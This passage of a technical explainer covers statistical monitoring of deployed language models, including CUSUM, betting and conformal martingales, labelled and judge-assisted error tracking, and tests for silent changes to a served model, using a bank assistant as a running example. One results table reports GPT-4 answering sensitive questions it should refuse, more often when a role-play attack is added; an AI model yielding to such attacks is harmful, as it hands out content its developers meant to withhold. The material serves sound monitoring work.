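*SHIFT-JEV*, which monitors language models that choose between listed options, set its alarm levels on 200 simulated streams without a shift, so that at most 5% would raise an alarm. On fresh streams without a shift, its detectors had false alarm rates of 2% to 10%, and the researchers concluded that their calibration was somewhat optimistic. Some spread is unavoidable because the threshold depends on the ten most extreme of the 200 streams, so a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate could easily have an actual rate anywhere from 2% to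 8%.

A false alarm rate also needs a time span. In *SHIFT-JEV*, the test streams that contain a shift are 400 decisions long. If a 5% rate applied to every 400 conversations, the bank would go through 25 such stretches a day and have a 72% chance of at least one false alarm.

### CUSUM

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations over time, so the bank doesn't have to choose a window. The method goes back to a 1954 paper by Page. The bank first decides on the smallest change worth detecting, such as a rise from 200 to 220 loan conversations in the daily sample of 1,000. It takes the midpoint, 210, and updates a running total every day:

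Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 210),

where xₜ is the day's count. On normal days, the count averages ten below the midpoint, so the total keeps returning to zero. After the rise, it grows by an average of ten a day. The bank raises an alarm when the total exceeds 40.

| Day | Loan conversations | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204 | 0 + 204 − 210, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 195 | 0 + 195 − 210, raised to 0 | 0 |
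| 3 | 222 | 0 + 222 − 210 | 12 |
| 4 | 217 | 12 + 217 − 210 | 19 |
| 5 | 224 | 19 + 224 − 210 | 33 |
| 6 | 219 | 33 + 219 − 210 | 42 (alarm) |

None of these counts falls outside the band of 175–225, so the daily test would have raised no alarm.

By a standard approximation, the CUSUM would run for an average of about two years before a false alarm and take about five days to detect the rise to 220. A one-day limit with the same frequency of false alarms would be 238 and would take about 13 days on average to detect the rise. If the bank lowered the CUSUM threshold to 30, the average delay would fall below four days, but false alarms would come nearly twice a year. The bank would also need a second CUSUM to detect falls, which would have false alarms of its own.

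These figures assume that one day's count doesn't affect the next. Xie points out in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) that interactions with a deployed language model depend on each other, for example because users adapt to earlier replies. If days with many loan questions tend to cluster, the total climbs more easily and false alarms become more frequent. Replaying real logs is a useful check on the approximation.

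*SHIFT-JEV* shows how much depends on the quantity a CUSUM adds up. Each test stream had 200 ordinary decisions followed by 200 more, of which 25%, 50% or 100% came from a changed source. The researchers ran 50 streams for each source at each of these levels, and some kinds of shift had several sources, such as three new subject areas. These are some of the detection rates at the 100% level for Qwen3-0.6B, the smaller of two models in the test, with the average delay in brackets:

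| Detector | New subject area | Requests that no option covers | Label shift | False alarms without a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on distance from reference inputs | 97% (12 decisions) | 98% (7) | 0% | 6% |
| CUSUM on uncertainty (entropy) | 33% (19) | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Chi-squared test on predicted options | 97% (10) | 94% (10) | 95% (37) | 6% |

Under label shift, each input still looked ordinary and the model was just as confident, so no threshold on those signals would have helped. The chi-squared test detected the shift because the mix of predicted options changed. The test's detection rate for label shift fell to 80% when only half of the later inputs came from the changed source. These were abrupt changes to public datasets, and a gradual change at a bank would probably take longer to detect.

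### Betting against "no change"

An anytime-valid test lets the bank check for drift after every conversation without increasing the overall chance of a false alarm. It works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis that nothing has changed. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets it on the next conversation, at odds that would be fair if the null hypothesis were true.

For instance, the gambler might bet that the share of loan conversations has risen from 20% to 30%. Each loan conversation multiplies the wealth by 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5, and every other conversation multiplies it by 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875. If the share is still 20%, the average factor is

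0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1,

so the gambler can't expect to gain. The bank raises an alarm if the wealth ever reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an α of 5%. By a result called Ville's inequality, the probability that this ever happens without a change is at most α.

To see why, imagine 1,000 such gamblers at banks where nothing has changed, each of whom stops on reaching 20. Because the bets are fair, their average wealth is expected to stay at 1, for a total of 1,000. On average, then, at most 50 of them can reach 20, however long they bet, because more than 50 gamblers with 20 each would have more than 1,000.

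If the share rises to 30% at the start, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of 0.028 per conversation. It needs to grow by ln 20 ≈ 3.0, which takes about 106 conversations, or 15 minutes of the bank's traffic.

A late change is much harder to detect this way. While the share stays at 20%, the gambler loses an average of 0.026 per conversation on the same logarithmic scale. If the change comes after a day of 10,000 conversations with no change, the gambler would need about 9,200 more conversations to recover the losses and reach 20. CUSUM avoids this problem because its total never falls below zero.

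### Conformal test martingales and WATCH

The bets above require the bank to know the normal share of loan conversations. A conformal test martingale needs only a way to score how unusual each message is, such as its distance from typical messages. (A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current one, like the gambler's wealth in a fair game.)

The software ranks each new score among the earlier ones. Its conformal p-value is the share of all scores, including the new one, that are at least as high, with ties broken at random. If a message is more unusual than all but one of 99 reference messages, its p-value is between 1% and 2%. As long as nothing changes, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores.

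The gambler bets that they are no longer spread evenly. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use the factor

1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where ε is −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.02 multiplies the wealth by 1.48, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. Their strategy divides the wealth among the three options and keeps moving some of it between them. No single message can multiply the wealth by more than 1.5, so an alarm at 20 takes at least eight messages.

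A standard conformal test martingale also raises alarms about harmless changes. WATCH is designed to adapt to mild covariate shift by weighting the reference data. For example, if phone users go from 20% to 40% of the bank's customers, each reference conversation with a phone user would count twice as much, and each of the others three quarters as much. A second martingale, which uses only the inputs, determines when this adaptation starts.

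WATCH's main martingale scores each input together with its correct answer, for example by the size of the model's error. If the main martingale raises an alarm while the input martingale shows no change, the likely cause is concept drift. If both show a change, the inputs may have moved too far from the reference data for the weights to compensate.

Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data on the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, averaged over 20 runs. WATCH adapted to a somewhat younger population without raising an alarm, but raised alarms for a much older population and for a change like a new infection that is especially severe in children. They also report better results than earlier methods on real datasets. They later corrected the theory by adding an assumption that the guarantee needs. The bank's main obstacle is that someone has to supply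 the correct answers.

### Keeping new data out of the reference

Standard conformal test martingales add each new message to the reference sample. After a change, this sample fills up with changed messages, so later ones stop looking unusual. If the sample has 1,000 messages when the change happens, changed messages will make up half of it after another 1,000 arrive. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) notes that the problem is worst when the change comes early, while the sample is still small.

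A fixed reference sample avoids this, but its own quirks then affect every comparison, like the unlucky sample with 22% loans. A 2026 method by Shaer and colleagues charges the gambler a fee on each bet to allow for this error. With 1,000 reference messages and 95% confidence in the sample, a standard formula gives a fee of

√(ln(2 / 0.05) / 2,000) ≈ 0.043.

The average rank is normally 0.5, and it must move by more than 0.043, to above 0.543 or below 0.457, before the bets can build up evidence of drift. With 10,000 reference messages, this margin falls to 0.014. The 5% limit on false alarms holds only if the reference sample isn't unusually unrepresentative. Allowing a 5% chance that it is raises the overall limit to 9.75%.

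Kuang and Xia avoid the fee by calculating exactly how the ranks depend on each other. Nine reference scores create ten slots for a new score, each with a probability of 10%. If the first new score lands in the top slot, that slot is probably wider than the others, and the probability that the second lands there too is 2/11, or 18%. In general, the probability of slot j for new message t is

(1 + number of earlier new messages in slot j) / (n + t),

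where n is the number of reference messages. The gambler bets against these probabilities, and the overall false alarm limit is simply α.

One version tests whether scores have generally risen or fallen, and another tests whether they have moved towards both extremes or towards the middle. The first version reached 80% detection sooner than the method with the fee in all the simulated settings that Kuang and Xia took from Shaer and colleagues. The second detected symmetrical changes that the older method almost never found.

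A fixed reference sample still limits what the test can detect. The slot probabilities adapt to the new messages, so if a change happens at the start of monitoring, the average signal per message falls to roughly half its original strength by message n. Kuang and Xia prove that, for a given reference size, every method that makes no assumptions about the distribution has a ceiling on its power, so more monitoring can't fully make up for a small reference sample.

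*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) addresses the losses a gambler builds up before a late change by dividing the initial wealth among many gamblers, each of whom holds cash until a different starting time. The one who starts just after the change has lost nothing. If the bank gave 10,000 gamblers equal shares, that gambler would have to turn 1/10,000 into 20. For the rise to 30% loans, this takes about 430 conversations, compared with 9,200 for a gambler who had been betting all day.

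Liu and colleagues' actual method learns its bets and allows for an unlimited number of starting times. They found that the median delay of the older method with the fee grew about ninefold when the change came after 4,000 normal observations. When changes came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations, their method detected them two to five times faster than earlier martingales, on both simulated data and ImageNet-C, a set of artificially degraded photographs. But doubling the length of a run slightly more than quadruples the computation, so the bank might have to feed the method hourly summaries instead of single messages.

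### Ever raising a false alarm, or how often

CUSUM and anytime-valid tests limit false alarms in different ways. A CUSUM is set to have a certain average time to a false alarm, which limits how often false alarms occur, but one is practically certain if the test runs long enough. If the average is two years, the chance of a false alarm is about 39% in the first year and more than 99% within ten years. An anytime-valid test at 5% keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 5%, however long it runs.

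The stronger guarantee makes detection slower. Liu and colleagues prove that the delay must grow at least logarithmically with the time before the change. The added delay is short when the change is large. If the bank's quiet period lasted three years instead of one day, detecting a rise to 30% loans would take about 250 more conversations, or 36 minutes. Detecting a rise to 22% would take about 5,700 more, or over half a day.

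A bigger problem for a system that runs for years is that the guarantee holds only if nothing ever changes. The bank will launch products, change its fees and gain new customers. A sensitive test will eventually raise a correct alarm about a change that nobody needs to fix. Staff will then update the reference sample and restart the test, and each restart brings a new 5% chance of a false alarm.

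For routine monitoring, it is therefore better to limit how often false alarms occur. The bank can translate this limit into staff time, and it can tolerate an unnecessary review every year or two. It can still use betting methods. Liu and colleagues describe e-detectors, which start a new betting process at every step and guarantee an average time to a false alarm without assuming a particular distribution. The stricter guarantee makes more sense for an alarm that automatically takes the assistant out of service, because even one false alarm would cut off thousands of customers.

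## When does a change in inputs make the model less reliable?

A change in inputs makes the model less reliable when it brings in more of the inputs that the model handles badly. Suppose the bank's assistant gives wrong answers in 5% of conversations about accounts, 10% of those about cards and 12% of those about loans. (These rates replace the 4% in the earlier examples.) With the original mix of 50/30/20, the total error rate is

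0.50 × 5% + 0.30 × 10% + 0.20 × 12% = 7.9%.

After the shift to 40/30/30, the overall error rate is 8.6%, a rise of only 0.7 percentage points. A drift test with 1,000 conversations in each sample would almost certainly detect this shift, but it is benign if the bank tolerates a rise of two points. Loans would have to replace accounts until they made up about 49% of conversations before the error rate passed that limit of 9.9%.

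Now suppose the mix stays at 50/30/20, but the bank changes its loan rules and the assistant keeps giving the old answers. If its error rate on loans rises to 40%, its overall error rate rises to 13.5%. Another 560 customers a day get a wrong answer, and an input monitor can't detect the problem because customers ask the same questions as before.

Input drift can even reduce errors. If the topic mix moved to 70/20/10, the error rate would fall to 6.7%. These calculations assume that the error rate within each topic changes only if the loan rules change. But if the assistant misreads the short fragments that phone customers send, errors could rise in every topic while the topic shares stay the same.

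### Testing for a harmful rise in errors

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test the errors instead of the inputs. They track the risk, which is the average of a score between fixed limits. If the score is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, the risk is the error rate. As in Dolin and colleagues' performance test, the null hypothesis is that the risk in production exceeds the source risk (the risk in the reference period) by no more than a tolerance, ε.

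The bank knows neither risk exactly, so it estimates both from labelled conversations. From the reference sample, it calculates an upper confidence bound U on the source risk. From production, it calculates a lower confidence bound L, which it updates as new labels arrive. The bank raises an alarm when

L > U + ε.

At that point, even a lower bound on the current error rate is too far above a high estimate of the old one. The lower bound has to be anytime-valid because the bank checks it repeatedly.

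If people find 79 errors in 1,000 reference conversations, the 97.5% upper bound on the source risk is about 9.8%. With a tolerance of two points, the alarm limit is 11.8%. If the production bound also has 97.5% confidence, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This guarantee holds for any type of shift, even if the inputs keep changing throughout.

The test needs labels from production, but they can arrive late and in batches. The bank doesn't have to label every conversation, only a representative sample.

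The test may also need many production labels. If the error rate is 13.5% from the first day of monitoring, the bank needs about 2,600 labelled conversations on average, even with the best possible bets, because 13.5% is close to the limit of 11.8%. With 10,000 labelled conversations in the reference sample, the limit falls to about 10.5%, and 800 production labels are enough. Labelling a large reference sample is expensive, but the bank only has to do it once. If the bank instead sets a fixed limit, such as an error rate of 9.9%, it has no source risk to estimate and needs about 450 labels.

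Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small neural network on clean images of handwritten digits, then gave it images in which they had blurred the digits, drawn a zigzag over them or moved them within the image. The images came in batches of 50. They tested whether the network's error rate had risen by more than ten percentage points, and ran each case 50 times. The test raised no alarm on clean images, and only moving the digits was consistently harmful. To a person, that is arguably the mildest of the three alterations, so the bank shouldn't judge by eye whether a change in its inputs is harmful.

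Whether a change counts as harmful also depends on the score used. A rise in loan errors from 12% to 20% adds only 1.6 points to the bank's total error rate, which is within the tolerance, although two-thirds more loan customers get wrong answers.

### The average since the start and the error rate today

When the risk may vary over time, Podkopaev and Ramdas test the running risk, the average risk since monitoring began. This makes the test slow to detect an increase after a long period of low error. If the bank's error rate is 7.9% for 30 days and then jumps to 13.5%, the average takes 17 days after the jump to pass 9.9% and more than two months to pass 11.8%.

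Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, monitor the current risk instead. Their null hypothesis is that the risk has stayed within a fixed limit at every step. In their betting test, each labelled decision multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + λ(z − limit),

where z is the score for that decision and λ sets the size of the bet. With a limit of 10% and λ = 0.3, a wrong answer multiplies the wealth by 1.27 and a correct one by 0.97. The wealth tends to shrink at an error rate of 7.9% and to grow at 13.5%.

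This method makes no assumption about the kind of shift, but it needs the correct answer after each decision. Timans and colleagues tested it on satellite images, among other data, using a classifier trained on 11 years of images and deployed on the next five. A plain running average, with no allowance for chance, raised too many false alarms. The betting methods kept false alarms within the limit but took longer to detect a real rise.

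As in other betting tests, a late change takes longer to detect. Using only recent observations makes the test faster but increases the risk of false alarms.

Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, calculate one confidence interval forwards from the start of the data and another backwards from the latest observation, and raise an alarm when the two no longer overlap. They prove an upper limit on the average detection delay that, once there is enough data from before the change, doesn't increase if the change happens later.

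The method occasionally raises a false alarm. If each interval has an error probability of α, the average time to a false alarm is at least about 1/(2α) observations. For α = 0.1%, that is 500 labels, or five days if the bank labels 100 conversations a day. To guarantee an average of 500 days, the bank would need an α of 0.001%. The version for harmful shifts counts any rise in average error as harm, so the bank would have to add its own tolerance.

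### Estimating errors without labels

If the bank knows the error rate for each topic, it can estimate the overall error rate without new labels by averaging those rates, weighted by today's topic shares, as in the calculation that gave 8.6%. This works as long as the rates within each topic stay the same. After the change in loan rules, the estimate would still be 7.9%, although the true rate was 13.5%.

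Another option is to estimate the error rate from the model's own confidence. If the assistant is 90% confident in each of 1,000 answers, and its confidence is accurate, about 100 of the answers are wrong. NannyML, an open-source monitoring tool, uses this idea. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) points out that the method is circular, because concept drift makes the confidence itself inaccurate. The assistant would be just as confident in answers based on the old loan rules, so the estimate would be too optimistic when the bank most needed it.

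*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model to predict the first model's errors. This can be easier than predicting the correct answers. For example, if the first model does badly on questions about joint loans, the second model only has to recognise such questions.

The predictions are rough, so Amoukou and colleagues use them only to flag cases that are likely to have large errors. They set the threshold for flagging on labelled reference data. In one example, they choose the threshold that finds the most real errors while keeping false flags below 20% of all flagged cases.

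Suppose the bank's error estimator flags 60 of the 1,000 reference conversations, and 48 of these contain errors. The other 12 are false flags, or 1.2% of all conversations. If the estimator later flags 12% of production conversations, and false flags haven't become more common, at least 10.8% of conversations contain errors. This is above 9.9%, so the bank has reason to raise an alarm after allowing for chance.

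A second version of the test compares the 10.8% with the 4.8% of reference conversations that the estimator correctly flagged. This version detects smaller rises because the 4.8% leaves out the 31 errors that the estimator missed. But it could also raise an alarm if the total number of errors stayed the same and the estimator found more of them.

Both versions assume that false flags are no more common in production than in the reference data, on average since monitoring began. If customers started sending unusual messages that the assistant handled well, the estimator might flag many of them and cause a false alarm. The estimator can also miss errors even when the assumption holds. After the loan rules change, it still flags 6% of conversations, so the bank gets no alarm. The assumption still holds because false flags become rarer, if anything, since some of the flagged answers that used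 to be right are now wrong.

Amoukou and colleagues simulated thousands of shifts on four datasets, including house prices and credit applications. The second version of their method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler method that tracked the average predicted error detected 67%, with 41% false alarms. This is a good result given that the error estimators explained only about 10% to 26% of the variation in errors.

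They also used US census data to test models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained a model for each state on 2014 data and applied it to other states and years. The test detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 2% of its alarms were false. An alarm from such a test deserves attention, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the model is still reliable, because the test missed about half of the harmful shifts.

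### Why inputs alone can't reveal every change

Suppose two banks run the same assistant and receive the same mix of customer messages, but only one has changed its loan rules. Both also run the same monitor, which uses only the messages and the assistant's replies. The replies depend on the messages and not on the new rules, so the monitor's measurements have the same distribution at both banks, and it raises an alarm with the same probability in each case. If its false alarm rate is 5%, its probability of detecting the rule change is also 5%.

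The difference between the banks isn't in the data, so more data, a better embedding or a better error estimator can't help. Any label-free method depends on an assumption about how correct answers relate to inputs, which inputs alone are not enough to verify.

Solozobov's simulation on about 590,000 card transactions fits this argument. A combination of indirect signals detected every case in which the inputs changed, but it did not detect concept drift when the inputs stayed the same. Fraudsters have a reason to cause this kind of drift, since a new fraud works best if it looks like ordinary spending.

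### A few human labels and many machine labels

The bank could have a language model judge thousands of answers a day, but the judge makes mistakes of its own. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* uses a small number of human labels to correct for these mistakes. Its estimate is

η × (machine error rate on unlabelled cases) + (human error rate on labelled cases) − η × (machine error rate on the same labelled cases),

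where η sets how much the estimate relies on the machine.

Suppose the judge finds errors in 12% of 1,500 conversations. In another 100 conversations, people find errors in 14 and the judge finds errors in 11. With η = 1, the estimate is 12% + 14% − 11% = 15%.

The estimate is correct on average even if the judge is poor, as long as the people label a random sample of the same traffic and η depends only on earlier data. The rest of the test works like Podkopaev and Ramdas's and has the same kind of guarantee.

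A good judge makes the estimate more precise. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, n the number of human labels and N the number of unlabelled cases, the best choice of η gives the same precision as

n / (1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N))

human labels alone. For the bank's 100 labels and 1,500 unlabelled conversations, a correlation of 0.7 makes the 100 labels worth about 185. A correlation of 0.2 makes them worth only 104.

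The combined estimate for one step can fall below 0% or above 100%, so the confidence bounds have to allow for a wider range of values. A weak judge may not add enough precision to make up for this, and detection could then be slower than with human labels alone.

The experiment tested the method on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model that answered questions on subjects such as medicine and common sense. At each step, the monitor received one question with a true label and 15 with only machine labels. From step 200, the mix included harder questions that a larger model had failed to answer. The true running risk passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised its alarm at around step 500, compared with 530 for the test that used only the true labels. This shortened the delay from 250 steps to about 220, a modest improvement for 15 machine labels per step.

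The results depended on which model supplied the machine labels. The table shows the average step at which the alarm went off, with η fixed at 1 and with η adjusted to past data:

| Labelling model | η fixed at 1 | η adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

With a fixed η, the weakest model gave almost no advantage over using the true labels alone. Adjusting η reduced the reliance on that model and recovered some of the advantage. GPT-4.1 cut the delay by about a third, to 170 steps, and newer models may do better.

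These delays don't predict the bank's delays. By default, the experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a limit of 5% would make every method slower. The change was also artificial, because the researchers chose questions for their difficulty.

In a similar experiment on images with increasing noise, the true risk passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the test that used only true labels raised one at about step 800. A label-free method by Schirmer and colleagues raised no alarm before the experiment ended. In this experiment, one true label per step was more useful than a large amount of unlabelled data.

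### Late and missing outcomes

Sometimes nobody can label a case until its outcome is known, however much the bank pays. Solozobov calls the time between a decision and its outcome the blind period. A card issuer may learn that a payment was fraudulent only days or weeks later, when the customer reports it. In medicine, the outcome can take months or years.

A blind period adds to the detection delay. If the bank had to wait 30 days for each label, the change in loan rules would cause 16,800 extra wrong answers before the first useful label arrived. The bank can avoid most of this wait for a chat assistant by having staff check answers against the current rules, but it can't do this for a model that predicts whether a borrower will repay.

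Labels that arrive at different speeds can also distort the error rate. Suppose 40% of complaints about wrong answers arrive within a week and the rest over the next two months. Last week's conversations will then seem to have 60% fewer errors than those from the spring. The bank should compare conversations of the same age, for example by counting only the complaints that arrive within seven days of each conversation. This is quick, but the bank has to check from time to time that customers still take about as long to complain as they used to.

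Some outcomes can't be observed. A bank can see whether people repay the loans it grants, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. If a model starts rejecting good customers, the repayment record may even improve. Similarly, if the bank's AI assistant wrongly tells customers they aren't eligible for a loan, many will leave without complaining.

Complaints are a poor substitute for a labelled sample, because the share of errors that customers complain about varies by topic. Suppose they complain about 4% of wrong answers on accounts, 10% on cards and 20% on loans. With the original mix, 10,000 conversations lead to 88 complaints. When the mix shifts to 40% accounts, 30% cards and 30% loans, they lead to 110. Complaints rise by 25%, but errors rise by only 9%, from 790 to 860. The statistical guarantees don't cover this problem, because they hold only if the labelled cases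 represent the traffic.

The bank has to collect more data to learn about the missing outcomes. It could have staff review a random sample of rejected applications, or it could approve small loans for a few randomly chosen applicants just below the cut-off. The second option costs money and gives no information about applicants far below the cut-off.

### Which conversations to label

A simple random sample is the safest choice because it needs no assumptions. With 500 labels a day and an error rate of 7.9%, chance typically moves the estimate by about 1.2 percentage points.

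The bank can detect a change in one topic with fewer labels by monitoring each topic separately. When the loan error rate jumps from 12% to 40%, the total error rate rises by only 5.6 points. With a fixed limit of 14% for loans, the bank needs about 20 loan labels to detect the jump, which it gets from 100 randomly chosen conversations. This figure takes into account splitting the 5% false alarm limit among the three topics. With the fixed limit of 9.9% on the total, the bank needs about 450 conversations.

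Another way to improve precision is to label more of the conversations that an error estimator flags. In the earlier example, the estimator flags 600 of 10,000 conversations, and 80% of these contain errors. The other 9,400 have an error rate of 3.3%. If the bank labels 250 conversations from each group, it finds errors in about 42% of its sample, which is far from the true rate. It has to weight each group by its share of the traffic:

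0.06 × 80% + 0.94 × 3.3% = 7.9%.

Labeling more unflagged than flagged conversations gives a more precise estimate than an equal split, because the unflagged group is so large that most of the uncertainty comes from it. With about 60 labels for flagged conversations and 440 for the rest, chance typically moves the estimate by less than 0.9 points. A random sample would need nearly 1,000 labels to be as precise.

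The bank shouldn't label only flagged conversations. The error estimator was trained on old mistakes, so it may not flag answers that became wrong when the loan rules changed. Every conversation needs a known, nonzero chance of being selected for labeling, or the bank can't correct the estimate for the conversations it didn't label.

### Early warning or direct measurement

Monitoring inputs is fast and needs little data, since half an hour of the bank's traffic is usually enough to detect the move to 40/30/30. If loans suddenly rose to 60% of conversations and accounts fell by the same amount, the bank could use its known error rates to estimate a total error rate of 10.7% the same day. During a long blind period, the bank may have no other kind of evidence.

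Monitoring errors directly takes longer and costs more, but an alarm means something is wrong with the answers. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that alarms about benign shifts cause delays and unnecessary expense. Operators who see many such alarms may also start to ignore the monitor. Better input monitoring can't replace labels, because the worst change in the bank's example doesn't change the inputs.

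The bank can use input alarms to decide where to look, and error alarms to decide whether to retrain the assistant or take it out of service. When the mix of topics changes but the topics look familiar, a quick calculation may be enough. For a new kind of question, the bank needs to label answers because it has no error rate yet. If customers start asking about cryptocurrency, staff could check 50 of the answers that day. If they find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate for such questions is about 6%, which is low enough to leave the assistant running while they label more.

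## How can users detect that the served model has changed?

A provider can change the served model without changing the endpoint's name. It might install new weights (the numbers a model learns in training), edit its own system prompt, or save money through quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Even if the weights and the prompt stay the same, new serving software or different chips can shift the outputs slightly, and a router may send some requests to a smaller model at busy times.

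After such a change, the bank's old test results describe a model that its customers no longer use. *Silent Updates* (2026) raises the same problem for regulators, because the model described in a provider's compliance documents may not be the one the provider now serves.

An input monitor can't reveal such a change, so the bank has to send the endpoint the same prompts again and compare the new replies with the old ones. Because a model rarely gives the same reply every time, the bank also has to distinguish a change in the model from ordinary variation.

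### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI offered these as separate versions, so the study isn't evidence of a silent change. It does show how much one product could change in three months. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

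| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Says correctly whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writes code that passes its tests exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code after removal of any surrounding text | 52% | 70% |
| Gives the exact answer to multi-step questions as part of a search agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Answers medical exam questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Answers sensitive questions it should refuse | 21% | 5% |
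| Answers them when a role-play attack is added | 78% | 31% |

Many readers took the first version of the paper to mean that GPT-4 had become less able. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that its test used only prime numbers. When they added 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". On a test containing only primes, this switch looks like an almost total loss of ability.

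The final version of the paper, which the table uses, has 500 primes and 500 composites, so June's 51.1% is about what a model would get by always answering "composite". March's 84% is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's result, but the two teams chose different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, so a model could not identify a composite from its last digit. The March version may have recognised the easy composites and guessed at the hard ones.

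The June version produced less working code mostly because it put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running. With the marks removed, more of its programs were correct than the March version's. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore distinguish a model's capability from its behaviour, and found no evidence that the capability had declined. They add that this distinction is little comfort to someone whose product has stopped working.

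Chen and colleagues also measured ordinary variation between runs, which any such comparison needs. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed. When they ran the same version twice, only 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version.

### Comparing whole replies

Most of these tasks need questions with known answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) instead compares the endpoint's replies with those from a reference, so nobody has to mark them. The tester sends the same prompts to both. The reference can be a trusted copy of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, or the same endpoint at an earlier date. The bank's provider keeps its weights private, so the bank would have to use earlier replies.

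The null hypothesis is that both sources give every possible reply with the same probability. The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, as in the comparison of customers' messages, but with a simpler measure of similarity: the number of positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. For example, "Your card is blocked" and "Your card is frozen" match in three of four words. If replies match less often across the two samples than within each, the model has probably changed.

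Gao and colleagues tried this on five open-weight models with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each. At a 5% false alarm rate, the median probability of detecting a quantized or watermarked version was 77.4%. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as a particular model's. The test detected the mildest quantization, from 32 bits per weight to 16, much less often.

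In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as faithful, and still found that 11 endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and Together AI's passed every one. The researchers disclose in their paper that one of them co-founded Together AI, and state that none of the providers knew about the work before publication.

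### One token and its probabilities

Each of those audits cost less than a dollar, but running one every hour would be expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method that needs only one token of output.

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. Some endpoints also return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called log-probabilities. The method uses them as follows:

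1. The software sends the single letter "x", asks for one token and records the log-probabilities that come with it, usually between five and 20.
2. It repeats the request, for example ten times. The values fluctuate even if the model stays the same, because they depend slightly on which other requests the server is processing and on which chip does the work.
3. If a token is missing from one of the lists, the software gives it the lowest value in that list.
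4. It averages each token's log-probabilities, separately for the old and new samples.
5. It takes the absolute difference between the two averages for each token and averages these differences.
6. It gets a p-value from many random splits of the pooled responses, as the drift monitor does for customers' messages.

Suppose the bank's endpoint returns three tokens:

| Token | Old average | New average | Difference |
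|---|---|---|---|
| Hello | −0.50 | −0.62 | 0.12 |
| Hi | −1.20 | −1.05 | 0.15 |
| It | −3.00 | −3.09 | 0.09 |

The average difference is 0.12. If only four of 1,000 random splits give at least 0.12, the p-value is 0.4%, and the bank has good evidence of a change after 20 requests. The probability of "Hello" has fallen from 61% to 54%. The bank would need about 1,100 replies from before the change and 1,100 from after it to detect that drop reliably by counting how often the model says "Hello".

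One arbitrary prompt can be enough to detect a change, because most changes to a model affect all its weights and so affect its replies on every subject. Chauvin and colleagues tested this on 290 versions of five open-weight models, which they altered by training them further on a few conversations, deleting some of the weights or adding random noise to the weights. The detection score below is the probability that comparing the original with an altered model gives a larger difference than comparing the original with itself. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1.

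| Method | Detection score | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The costs are for one reply to each prompt every hour, at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. At that rate, ten new replies take ten hours to collect. Collecting ten every hour would cost about $1.40 a year with log-probability tracking. The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the difference in cost is much clearer than the difference in overall accuracy.

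Log-probability tracking was better at detecting the smallest changes. It reached a score of 0.9 when only about 0.1% of the weights were missing, while the algebra questions reached that score when about 6% were missing and model equality testing when half were. All three methods had trouble detecting low-rank adaptation, a low-compute form of training that changed the weights about 3,000 times less than ordinary training after one step.

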